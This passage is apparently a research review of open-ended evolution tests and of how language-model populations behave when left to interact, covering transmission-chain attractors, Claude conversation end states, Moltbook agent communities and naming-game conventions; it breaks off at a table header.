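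Channon's *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024) still listed Geb as the only self-contained artificial system to have passed the test. Channon measures an agent's complexity by its number of active genes, the gene-like sections that help to build its network. This number grows only logarithmically with the size of the world. He extrapolates that a population of 6.4 quadrillion agents would reach about 53 active genes per agent, compared with about 20,000 protein-coding genes in a mouse. Geb may therefore be unbounded by the test's definition but still unable to produce anything like an animal in any feasible time.

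### Rival definitions, and trivial systems that meet them

Some of the disagreement comes from using the term "open-ended evolution" for several things. According to Channon's summary, the report of a workshop in York distinguished the ongoing generation of adaptive novelty from ongoing growth of complexity. Adaptive novelty includes new adaptations, new kinds of entities, major transitions and improvements in the capacity to evolve. Complexity can grow in the entities or in their interactions. Tierra, for example, did better on novelty than on complexity.

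Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce. Let *L*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting the product of time *T* after seeing everything up to time *t*. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both:

- novel: for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with *L*(*t*, *T*′) > *L*(*t*, *T*)
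- learnable: for every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, *L*(*t*′, *T*) < *L*(*t*, *T*)

In the notebook example, a reader who stops on day 30 should find some later entries harder and harder to predict, but a reader who continues to day 50 should predict the day 60 entry better than the one who stopped. Endless thank-you notes are not novel, because they do not become harder to predict. Random words fail both conditions, because they are no harder to predict on day 90 than on day 60, and reading more of them does not improve the reader's predictions.

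But pure drift can meet this definition. Suppose a system produces one number a day, which goes up or down by one at random. On day *t*, the best prediction for a later day *T* is the current number, and the expected squared error is *T* − *t*. The error grows as the observer looks further ahead and shrinks as the observer sees more, so the sequence is both novel and learnable. An observer can exclude drift by choosing a different measure of error, but then the definition depends on the observer's judgement of what is worth predicting.

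Activity statistics, by contrast, use the shadow to remove drift, but they are open to a similar objection. Maley built toy models, reported that they met the criterion for unbounded activity, and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than this. Channon rejects the claim that they met it, because one model showed less new activity than its shadow, the other showed less mean activity, and Maley examined both only during their initial growth. Channon also reports that Stout and Spector tried to make "intuitively unlifelike" systems pass, using random drift, fixed goals and goals that changed at regular intervals, but none did. Frequent changes of goal encouraged innovation but made it harder for earlier innovations to persist.

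These failures make the revised test more credible, but they cannot show that every trivial system would fail. They also leave unsolved what Bedau and colleagues call the "emergence" problem, that an observer has to choose the components in advance and may miss a new kind. For example, a count of Tierra's genotypes would include a parasite as just one more genotype and miss the important novelty, which was its relationship to its host. Bedau and colleagues reply that major innovations usually leave traces at other levels. This reply works best for innovations as large as the origin of multicellular life, which would show up as a burst of activity among cell types.

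### Four proposed conditions

A system that fails these tests gives little indication of what it lacks. Soros and Stanley therefore proposed four conditions that they believe any system must meet for open-ended evolution:

- *A minimal criterion.* Individuals must do something nontrivial before they can reproduce, and the first individual must already be able to do it.
- *New opportunities.* New individuals must create new ways for others to meet the criterion.
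- *Individual choice.* Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
- *Room to grow.* The size and complexity of individuals must have no limit in principle.

On Earth, an organism meets the minimal criterion by building a working reproductive apparatus. Trees created new opportunities, since giraffes could not have evolved before them. Soros and Stanley leave competition and any measure of fitness out of their list of conditions. They argue that nobody can know in advance which forms will lead to later discoveries, so ranking individuals risks eliminating the ancestors of something new.

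They built a simulated world, Chromaria, to test the conditions. Its creatures start at the centre of a flat white area with coloured borders, and each has one chance to plant itself. It succeeds if the colours it senses there are close enough to its own. A creature that succeeds may reproduce when its turn comes, and its body stays in the world permanently, so later creatures can plant themselves on its colours. Evolution changes both the creatures' colours and the neural networks that steer them.

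Soros and Stanley removed only one condition, the creation of new opportunities. In the control runs the creatures could not sense each other, so the only places to plant were the original border and background. They did five standard and five control runs in each of two worlds, each lasting 50,000 reproductions. Creatures spread to new places and developed new colours only in the standard runs. The variance of the creatures' positions along their paths averaged 1,273 in the standard runs and 380 in the controls in one world, and 1,579 and 625 in the other.

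This is good evidence that planted bodies allowed behaviour to evolve that otherwise would not have, but it is weaker evidence about open-endedness. Creatures with more places to plant will travel more widely, and a high variance does not show that new behaviour was still appearing at the end. In one of the worlds, the standard runs typically ended with mostly black creatures in a ring around the centre. Soros and Stanley do not know what might follow, so the ring could be an attractor.

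The strictness of the minimal criterion may also matter. Soros and Stanley expect uninteresting results if the criterion is too easy to meet, and too narrow a search if it is too demanding. In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) call the criterion a lever on the speed and open-endedness of evolution, but add that little is known about how to use such levers.

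Soros and Stanley's conditions explain the results from Avida more easily than those from Tierra. Avida's organisms do not interact directly, so they create few opportunities for one another. Tierra's programs must copy themselves, and each new host created an opportunity for parasites, yet the programs' complexity levelled off. This suggests that opportunities can run out even when individuals create them. It does not refute Soros and Stanley, who leave open whether their conditions are sufficient.

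### What the conditions would mean for language-model agents

An observer applying these ideas to a population of language-model agents first has to decide what is inherited. Najarro and colleagues suggest that agents could pass on system prompts (their standing instructions), memory files and configurations, and that edits would act as mutations. Written procedures and tools can also spread without any agent reproducing. The components in the notebook might therefore be procedures, with the entries that reuse them as their "offspring".

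Mere presence in the notebook would be a poor measure of an entry's activity. If the twenty agents never delete anything, the notebook holds 20*d* entries after *d* days, and total activity is 10*d*(*d* + 1). By day 100 this comes to 101,000, even if every entry is a thank-you note. A shadow notebook would also keep every entry, so an entry would gain no normalized activity by lasting longer. The observer should instead count how often agents reuse an entry, and compare this with a shadow in which they pick entries at random. Even then, an entry might score well only because the underlying model tends to prefer that kind of text.

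A minimal criterion is what an agent or an entry must achieve before it is copied. The notebook as described has none, since an agent can copy an entry merely because it is on the latest page. A stricter rule might let a procedure spread only after it has caught a real error. In *TerraLingua*, agents must stay alive in a world with limited resources before they can reproduce.

Whether a new product creates opportunities depends on what other agents can do with it. A program that checks claims lets later agents attempt work whose results they could not otherwise trust, whereas yet another unrelated tip probably does not. Najarro and colleagues expect the range of possible actions to grow if agents can write tools that others inherit and recombine. *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (Chen, Badshah and colleagues, 2025) argues that most simulations with language models still use predefined tasks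 and fixed criteria for success. In such a simulation, an agent's invention may help others with the task but cannot change what counts as success.

Individual choice is easier to provide, because an agent can decide which pages to read, whom to answer and whether to act. Room to grow is less certain, because a notebook can become as long as its storage allows, but each agent's context window is limited. Agents can still use a procedure that is too long for the window if they can run it as a program or divide it into parts that they can use without reading the whole.

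## Where do small groups of language models end up when left to talk?

The simplest populations of language models have one or two members and receive almost no outside input. Each output becomes the next input, forming a closed loop. Researchers can run this loop hundreds of times to see whether it keeps ending in the same place, as it would if it had an attractor.

### How a small bias compounds

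Suppose a program scores how positive a text is, from −1 to 1, and a model moves every text it rewrites a tenth of the way towards a score of 0.8. A text with score *x* comes back with a score of 0.9*x* + 0.08. An angry text at −0.6 comes back at −0.46, a change that a reader might not notice. But the next copy of the model starts from −0.46 and moves the text to about −0.33. After ten rewrites the score is 0.31, and after fifty it is 0.79. A text that starts at 1 has almost the same score after fifty rewrites, 0.80.

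This process differs from drift because every step pulls towards the same score. It also differs from selection because each text has a single successor and does not compete with other texts.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for such effects in transmission chains, a design that psychologists have long used with people. A model receives a text and an instruction, and its output goes to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, for 50 steps. The researchers used six models and 20 human-written scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. The three instructions were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 1,800 chains. Programs scored every text for toxicity, positivity, length and difficulty (roughly,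 the years of schooling a reader needs).

One starting text was an angry comment in which a Vietnam veteran told someone who had mocked his service that they were not friends. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the writer was still ending the friendship. After 50 rounds of "inspiration", the text had become an appeal for authentic relationships, and after 50 continuations it was a loving farewell to a dead friend.

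The researchers measured the attraction by fitting a straight line that predicts a chain's final score from its initial one: final = *I* + *s* × initial. If *s* lies between −1 and 1, applying this line repeatedly moves the score toward *I*/(1 − *s*), which they call the attractor's position. They call 1 − *s* its strength. In the invented example, *s* over 50 steps is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so the strength is about 0.995, even though each rewrite covers only a tenth of the remaining distance.

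Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. To test whether this was because continuing a text gives a model more freedom, the researchers asked one model to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom strengthened the attraction for every property except length, probably because the input determines less of the output in an open task, which leaves more to the model's own tendencies.

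The first output in a chain can be a poor predictor of later ones. When the models wrote texts inspired by earlier ones, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

However, a high strength only shows that a chain's final score no longer depends on its starting point. Randomly scattered final scores would also give an *s* of about zero. With the two Llama 3 models, final positivity scores formed two clusters, which a single position describes poorly. The scores also do not measure repetition, since a model could keep adding new events to a story whose tone never changes. The clearest repetition occurred in a Mistral 7B chain about making Chinese chess accessible to disabled players. The number of hashtags rose from 12 to 283 in one step, and by step 45 the text consisted of hashtags with short slogans.

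### Conversations without a task

In an experiment reported in May 2025, Anthropic connected two instances of its model Claude Opus 4 and told them, for example, that they had complete freedom. In 90–100% of the conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation in 200 conversations of 30 turns. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

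Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains the drift toward spiritual talk as a compounding bias. On this account, Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, open-minded and curious, which gave it a slight tendency to talk about spiritual matters, and each instance then amplified the other's. This fits an Anthropic researcher's description, in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, of a gradual progression in which nearly all the conversations went through the same stages in the same order. A direct test would measure the bias in single replies and predict the end state from it. Perez and colleagues did something similar. They estimated attractors from the first ten steps of their chains, and the estimates matched the texts after 50 steps reasonably well.

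Later models ended up elsewhere. In April 2026 Anthropic published a comparison based on 200 conversations per model, again of 30 turns.

| Model | Most common topic | Frequent end state |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performative aspects of the exchange (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation (55%) |

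The bliss state disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. The set-up was the same for every model, so the particular end state must depend on the model, though many of them tended to end in some kind of repetition. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists no section on such conversations, so the pattern may have changed again.

The rules of the test probably cause some of this repetition. Each instance has to reply until the turns run out, even if both have finished. When Anthropic let the Claude Opus 4 instances end the conversation at any point, they ended it after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually had not reached the emoji or the silence. In a developer's informal test, *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, two instances agreed to stop but kept replying for dozens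 of exchanges.

### Choosing pictures and tasks

A loop can narrow even if it keeps receiving new material. Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures from 2008 to about 2016. A small neural network drew each picture by computing a colour for every position. The visitor picked the most interesting pictures, the site produced mutated offspring, and the visitor picked again. Visitors could publish a result for others to develop further, and together they found recognizable faces, insects and cars that nobody had set out to make.

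*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), a project with the company Sakana AI, replaced the visitors with vision-language models, which can read images as well as text. In each session, a new instance of Gemini 2.5 Pro saw 100 published pictures and either chose one to develop or started from random ones. It then selected parents from 15 pictures at a time for 20 generations and published one picture with a title. The researchers ran each condition six times, with 2,000 sessions per run.

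The researchers measured how well the pictures matched the names of 1,824 common objects, and how much the pictures varied in appearance and meaning. To measure variation in meaning, they compared captions that another model wrote for each picture. Higher scores are better.

| Who chose the pictures | Match to objects | Variety of appearance | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
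| Models, standard settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Models, with about a quarter of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Models, with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Chance alone | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

Under the standard settings, the models produced more recognizable pictures than chance did, but hardly more varied ones. Their archives contained dozens of slight variations on the same fox or fishbone. The models kept choosing the same few parents, even when random selection gave them more varied options.

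Memory helped only in small amounts. Models that saw only the current pictures kept publishing duplicates, and showing them one earlier step reduced this. With ten earlier steps, variety fell, and several runs filled up with almost photographic soda cans seen from above. Earle and colleagues suspect that the longer history reinforced the model's earlier choices. Variety recovered when the models saw the whole session, but the researchers also asked them to explain what was new about each picture, so the longer memory may not have been the cause.

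The 1,000 personalities were short descriptions of character traits, and the researchers added one at random to the model's instructions in each session. They raised the variety of meaning to the human level, but this score is misleading. Between 10% and 20% of the pictures in these archives were noisy patterns with no recognizable subject, which seem to have scored well because the captioning model identified so many different things in them. With only ten personalities, each tended to stay in its own part of the archive. One with a liking for terracotta produced a large set of nearly identical reddish squares.

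The models therefore fell short of the people, although the comparison rests on a single human archive. It also does not isolate the difference between human and artificial judgement, because Picbreeder had many users, who saw other things between sessions and so were never in a closed loop. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and focused more narrowly on perfecting particular forms.

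A single agent that chooses its own tasks can get stuck in a similar way. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave the small model Qwen3-4B tools to list, read and write files. In each run the agent set itself a task, tried to solve it and could save notes for the next run. Left alone, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs to detect perfect numbers and squares. The researchers attribute its choice of these common programming exercises to its training data.

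Some of the repetition arose simply because the agent failed to record that it had finished a task, or saved the result without the task, and so set itself the same task again. It chose the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to record each task together with its actions and the outcome. Nachkov and colleagues describe these patterns without counting them, and larger models may do better. However, *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) also found habits specific to each model, rather than random exploration, in 18 runs without a task. All the agents in those runs fell into cycles of reflecting and planning.

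### Whether an attractor means stagnation, and what moves a loop out of one

An attractor is stagnation only if nothing new appears once the loop has reached it. Exchanges of single emoji clearly qualify. But in a naming game, where agents try to agree on a name for something, settling on one name is the goal. Agents that repeatedly rephrase a text and preserve its original meaning have also done what they were instructed to do.

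Some conversations fall in between, accumulating new material for a while before they become repetitive. Anthropic studied conversations in which a user sends Claude Mythos Preview only the word "hi", over and over. After about seven puzzled turns, the model typically began some form of entertainment, often a serial story with recurring characters, and developed it over 50 to 100 turns. In one, eleven animals from "Hi-topia" set out to confront a villain called Lord Bye-ron. Eventually the replies shrank to an emoji or two, or to "hi". These conversations followed a predictable course, but the stories differed and their later episodes built on earlier ones. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026) likewise reports that groups of three agents with a decaying shared store did not collapse into repetition.

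An assigned task makes collapse less likely but does not rule it out. When Claude Opus 4 had a specific task or role in Anthropic's automated safety tests, about 13% of interactions reached the bliss state within 50 turns, while most of the free conversations reached similar themes within 30 turns. The comparison is rough because the model in the safety tests was not simply talking to another free instance of itself. Tasks that the models invent themselves seem to help less. Some conversations in the 2026 comparison began with a small joint project, but the models abandoned it within a few turns.

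Adding a different model is more likely to shift the attractor than to remove it. When Perez and colleagues alternated Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in one chain, the texts often, but not always, settled between the positions each model reached alone.

The effect of randomness depends on where it comes from. Perez and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often. This strengthened the attraction when the model was rephrasing or taking inspiration, perhaps because it loosened the link between input and output. In the picture-breeding experiment, by contrast, random selections overrode the model's preferences and made the archive more varied, but the pictures became less sharp. When at least half of the selections were random, the pictures also matched common objects less well.

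Tools do not guarantee that agents escape a loop either. When Nachkov and colleagues encouraged their agent to explore its files, it often read the same ones repeatedly. Occasional user feedback led it to choose different tasks in the next run, but the agent did not save the feedback, so the effect soon disappeared. In the telephone game, by contrast, every copy of the model received the instruction again, and a strict instruction kept weakening the attraction for all 50 steps. An outside input has a lasting effect on a loop only if it remains in what the models read, either because someone keeps supplying it or because the agents write it down.

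## Did the agents on Moltbook form a society?

Two or three models in a conversation are too few to form factions or institutions, but Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, gathered tens of thousands of active agents within days of its launch in late January 2026. Some soon appeared to be founding a religion and writing manifestos.

### How agents join and post

Agents on Moltbook write posts in topic forums called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote on them. Humans may read the site, but only agents are supposed to write there. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on the owner's computer and regularly works through a checklist. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the owner installs Moltbook as an add-on, the agent registers, and the owner confirms the registration by email and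 with a post on X. From then on, the agent repeatedly downloads a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and follows them step by step, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post.

Owners also write their own files, which set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), some owners probably direct their agents precisely and others leave them much freedom. An optional memory file carries notes from one session to the next, but *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that it typically lacks a full record of what the agent has read.

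The platform grew quickly, though less than its own figures suggested. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counted 149 agents on 30 January and more than 27,000 by 5 February. The homepage at one point showed over 2.8 million (*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, 2026). The Moltbook Observatory Archive, a public data set that researchers collect without posting on the site, contains only 179,062 agents after 100 days. In March, Meta bought Moltbook and hired its founders (Reuters, *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook*, 2026). The Archive's 3.1 million posts run to 6 May, so agents were still posting two months after the sale.

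### A stable average and unchanged agents

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) contains the most detailed test of whether these agents influenced each other. It analysed 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the launch to 8 February. A program turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The average embedding of each day's posts soon almost stopped changing, while the similarity between individual posts stayed low. Moltbook had not collapsed into a single theme, unlike the conversations between two Claude instances.

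The stable average is weak evidence of a shared culture, because agents that never read each other could produce it too. If each post comes independently from a fixed mix of topics, and two random posts have an average similarity of *r* = 0.1, where 1 is the maximum, then the averages of two days with *n* posts each have a similarity of about *r*/(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). That is 0.69 for 20 posts a day and 0.999 for 10,000. The average would therefore seem to settle just because the platform was growing.

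Li, Li and Zhou also tracked how quickly short phrases came into use and disappeared, and found that this turnover continued throughout. When they compared each post with the ten most similar posts from the same day, these clusters became tighter for about three days and then stopped tightening. By these measures, Moltbook was not stagnating. However, the researchers had first removed any post that agents repeated word for word more than 1,000 times. A new phrase also does not necessarily build on an old one.

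Individual agents usually changed little. For every agent with at least ten posts, the researchers compared the average meaning of its earlier posts with that of its later ones. Agents were as likely to move away from the platform's average as towards it. The agents that posted most shifted least, perhaps in part because an average over more posts is less noisy.

To test whether agents learned from votes, the researchers divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks of, for example, ten. In each block, they took the top and bottom 30% of posts by score. If an agent learned from votes, its next block would be more like the high-scoring posts and less like the low-scoring ones. The agents' posts shifted this way no more with the real scores than with randomly shuffled ones.

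The researchers also tested whether an agent's posts became more similar to someone else's post after the agent commented on it. They compared that post with, for example, the agent's last 20 posts before the comment and its first 20 after. On average, the later posts were no closer to it than the earlier ones, and the result was much the same for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

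Both tests have a baseline for chance, which makes them more convincing than the stable average. But agents had little feedback to learn from. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that more than half of all posts received no upvotes, and that a post's length, for instance, hardly predicted how many it got. The test of comments also covers only an agent's later posts, so it would miss any influence within a discussion.

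Li, Li and Zhou then looked for lasting leaders. They ranked the accounts each day by PageRank, which gives an account a high score if other high-scoring accounts comment on its posts. A few accounts stood out every day, but the set kept changing. The share of the total score held by the top accounts also fell sharply after the first days. This fall was largely unavoidable, because only 19 accounts were active on 28 January, so the top ten had to hold more than half of the total.

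Finally, the researchers posted 45 questions written as if by a newcomer, asking which posts to read, which accounts to follow or what a forum was about. Thirty of them received no comments. Five received comments that named accounts or posts, and these references were valid in only one case. Li, Li and Zhou conclude that the agents had no shared social memory. But the 30 unanswered questions do not test this, because an agent could know an account well and still ignore a newcomer.

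The researchers presented the paper at the CAIS conference in May 2026. A one-line summary on the conference website says Moltbook has "human-like socialization dynamics", but the abstract on the same page still reports that the agents barely adapted to each other and reached no consensus. The summary therefore seems to be a mistake rather than a new result.

### Religions and governments in words

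Zhang and colleagues studied the platform's first nine days and reported that governance, economies, tribal identities and religion emerged within three to five days. They searched all posts and comments for keywords and found about 100,000 mentions each for governance and the economy, and about 20,000 for religion. Fifty forums were about religion, and the most notable belonged to Crustafarianism, which had five tenets, a lobster god and a doctrine that consciousness is a form of "molting".

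The same study found very little conversation. Only 4.1% of the links between agents were reciprocal, meaning each had replied to the other. Of all comments, 88.8% replied directly to a post, and just 0.09% were two or more levels further down. Almost half of the forums fell silent within an hour of their creation.

These findings are compatible because keywords measure what agents write about, while replies measure whether they engage with each other. A model that has learned about religions from its training text can write a creed without other agents. Crustafarianism had 153 posts and 51 subscribers on a platform of 27,269 agents. Political vocabulary would be just as frequent if no agent read the proposals, so showing that the agents had organized a government would require something like a rule that some agents proposed and others obeyed, including agents who joined later.

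Reciprocity among the agents was low by human standards but well above chance, so they may not have ignored each other entirely. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite figures of 30–60% for human online communities and 22% for Twitter, although the Twitter figure counts follows rather than replies. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) mapped 68,207 links between 22,620 accounts and found a reciprocity of 1.09%, probably an underestimate because the data included only 11.6% of all comments. That is still some 80 times higher than the 0.013% or so expected if the same number of links were placed at random. A few extremely active accounts could be responsible for much of the difference, so a fairer comparison would keep each account's activity the same and randomize only whom it replied to.

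### After the first two weeks

Reciprocity on Moltbook was still only 3.3% in data that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected over 40 days, until 9 March, though a society might need more time to form. The data included 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, and in 91.4% of the discussions the author of the original post never joined in. Of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had been silent for more than two days when the study ended. Two days is a short cutoff, so an agent that posted once a week would often count as having left. Even so, many agents were active only briefly, so leaders and customs had little chance to last.

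Zerhoudi and colleagues also used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to identify six changes during this period. Hard limits, such as a maximum posting rate, changed the agents' behaviour immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist. After a redesign of the checklist in early March, daily posts fell by half. These are simple before-and-after comparisons, but the repeated pattern is good evidence that much of the agents' behaviour depended on the platform's instructions and, to that extent, was not self-organized.

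The longest study, *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), covers all 100 days of the Archive. It examines whether each of 42 active forums was developing its own language. Posts became significantly more similar to each other in 12 of the forums and significantly less similar in eight. The convergence was strongest in specialized forums, such as those on a digital currency or software for agents. The vocabularies of different forums grew apart, with their average difference rising from 0.39 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this rise could be noise, since the number of posts varied over time and word frequencies from small samples tend to differ more.

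The researchers then asked how the forums had changed. Agents that were active for at least ten weeks had not become more alike, so gradual learning is an unlikely explanation. Newcomers' first posts already resembled the forum they had chosen more than a random other forum (average similarity 0.47 against 0.34). Agents whose posts were typical of their forum also stayed slightly longer (3.69 weeks against 3.40). Li, Han and colleagues conclude that forums attract and keep suitable agents, and that the agents do not adapt.

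The second half of this mechanism is a weak form of selection, since the difference is two days. The evidence for the first half is ambiguous, because an agent can read a forum before writing there and imitate what it reads in its first post. A week-by-week analysis would not detect this adaptation, which happens within a single context window. The researchers checked whether the agents' profiles explained the match, and found that they explained only 5.6% of the variation. This makes simple sorting by declared interest less likely, but it does not rule out instant imitation.

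The results also depend on which forums a study includes. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 92.5% of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions and that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. Li, Han and colleagues left out the general forum, which 155,566 agents had used, and nearly all of the small ones. Distinct local cultures may therefore have developed in a few specialized forums but not across most of the platform.

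### How much came from humans

All of these studies face the problem that an agent's post may express what its owner wanted. Ning Li reports that security researchers found Moltbook's database unprotected on 31 January. The database showed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed. The flaw also let people post directly as any agent.

Ning Li tried to estimate human influence from the timing of posts. An agent that follows a schedule should post at regular intervals, while one whose owner sometimes tells it to post should be less regular. Li used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. Intervals of 4, 4 and 4 hours give 0, and intervals of 1, 1 and 10 hours give a value above 1. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by humans.

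| Coefficient of variation | Ning Li's interpretation | Share of 9,838 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Influenced by humans | 54.8% |

These are shares of accounts, not posts, and they exclude the 82% of authors with fewer than five posts. The threshold for autonomy is also very strict. If an agent checks Moltbook exactly every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only if *p* is above 0.75. An agent that posted after half of its checks would score 0.71 and count as unclear, even if no human intervened.

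A score above 1 requires bursts of posts, which both people and scripts can produce. Among the 100 most active accounts that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, 99 had irregular timing. The busiest typically waited 0.012 seconds between actions, far too short for a human. Using a script is still a form of human control, but it differs from an owner suggesting a topic.

Ning Li checks the method mainly against a 44-hour shutdown after the security breach, when the platform reset every agent's login. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Ning Li takes as a sign that human-operated agents returned first. But elsewhere in the same paper, Ning Li attributes a rise in accounts with regular timing after the restart to scheduled agents resuming before the human operators did. Without a set of accounts whose owners' role is known, the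 54.8% estimate remains very uncertain.

The evidence about particular episodes is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in the data up to 5 February, almost all of them on 5 February itself. When several of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the surge in comments between 4 and 6 February to a change in the instructions, but the four accounts must have contributed to it. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts, among 13.7% of agents.

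One of the most popular themes came from Moltbook's own instructions, which invited agents to "share something you helped your human with today". Before the shutdown, 17.2% of posts used phrases like "my human". The founding post of Crustafarianism, which announced that 63 seats for prophets were still free, came from an account that posted at irregular intervals. Ning Li infers that a human was probably behind it, which is plausible, but the timing alone does not establish it.

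Zhang and colleagues also noticed that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, and took this as indirect evidence that owners were running most agents interactively. But because OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, the pattern would also appear if owners switched their computers off at night.

### Scale, memory and incentives

Li, Li and Zhou conclude that neither scale nor density of interaction is enough to make agents socialize. Their evidence supports the claim about scale. If size guaranteed that agents would influence each other, they should have done so in a population of tens of thousands. Size may still matter, but measuring how much would require comparing similar agents in populations of different sizes.

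The claim about density is less secure, because Moltbook had a lot of interaction in total but little per agent. In Zhang and colleagues' data, agents replied to an average of about five others in nine days, and the median agent replied to nobody. Twenty agents that read the same notebook every day would interact much more densely.

Li, Li and Zhou attribute the lack of stable structure to the absence of shared memory. That may be right, but they did not compare agents with more and less memory, and the site's old posts were a kind of shared record. Moltbook's agents also lacked a common task and a stable membership, and either lack might explain the result. Experiments that vary only memory can separate these causes. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) takes a step toward this by placing the researchers' own agents on Moltbook and telling some not to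 read or write memory files.

The effect of incentives is even harder to assess. Thousands of posts on Moltbook contained commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens, and Li, Li and Zhou see this as a sign that agents coordinate quickly when there is something to gain. Yet Zhang and colleagues traced 2,411 copies of one such command to a single operation that used 136 agent names. The agents' owners could profit from the tokens, so the posts may show how owners respond to incentives but little about how agents do.

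A comparison with humans would also help. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how Moltbook's agents describe themselves, identifies the lack of a human comparison as its most important gap, since human forums about AI might show the same patterns. A controlled experiment on the effects of instructions would be fairly simple. Every agent downloads its checklist from Moltbook's server, so the operator could send different versions to randomly chosen agents and compare what they do.

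## When a population agrees on a convention, is it more than luck?

On Moltbook, owners and platform instructions shaped much of what the agents wrote, and most agents hardly interacted. Controlled experiments avoid both problems. Researchers give every agent the same model and instructions, pair them up, and see whether they all settle on the same word. They usually do, but that doesn't explain why they settle on one word rather than another.

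### The naming game

The naming game is a simple model of how a convention can form without a central authority. Each agent keeps a list of words for some object, and all the lists start empty. At each step, two agents meet at random, and one says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the other agent already has the word on its list, both delete all their other words. If not, the other agent adds it. Different pairs settle on different words at first, but the repeated deletions eventually leave the whole population with a single word.

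*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) replaced these simple agents with language models. The standard population had 24 agents. In each pairing, both agents picked a letter from a list of ten, shuffled each time. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent then learned what the other had picked, and its next prompt described its last five interactions and its score over them. The prompt described a game between two players and never mentioned a population. Agents therefore had a reason to match their current partner, but no reason to seek agreement across the population.

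Populations of all four models reached general agreement anyway. Those using Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a shared letter by round 15, where a round is as many pairings as there are agents. The older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed, in about the same number of rounds, and so did populations that could choose from all 26 letters.

This counts as self-organization because no one chose the letter and no agent could see the whole group. But the researchers supplied the reward and the list of options, so the agents organized themselves within narrow limits.

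### A preference that single agents did not show

Populations settled on some letters much more often than others, though each letter should be equally likely if they are interchangeable. The favoured letters differed between models. The cause was obvious when agents could choose from the whole alphabet. Most picked A before they had any history, and every population settled on A.

Favourites also appeared where agents had no initial preference. To study this, the researchers reduced the list to two letters, Q and M, asked each model for thousands of first choices with an empty memory, and then ran 40 populations per model. The last two columns of the table are from a later experiment, in which some agents tried to overturn an existing agreement.

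| Model | First choices for M | Populations that settled on M | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
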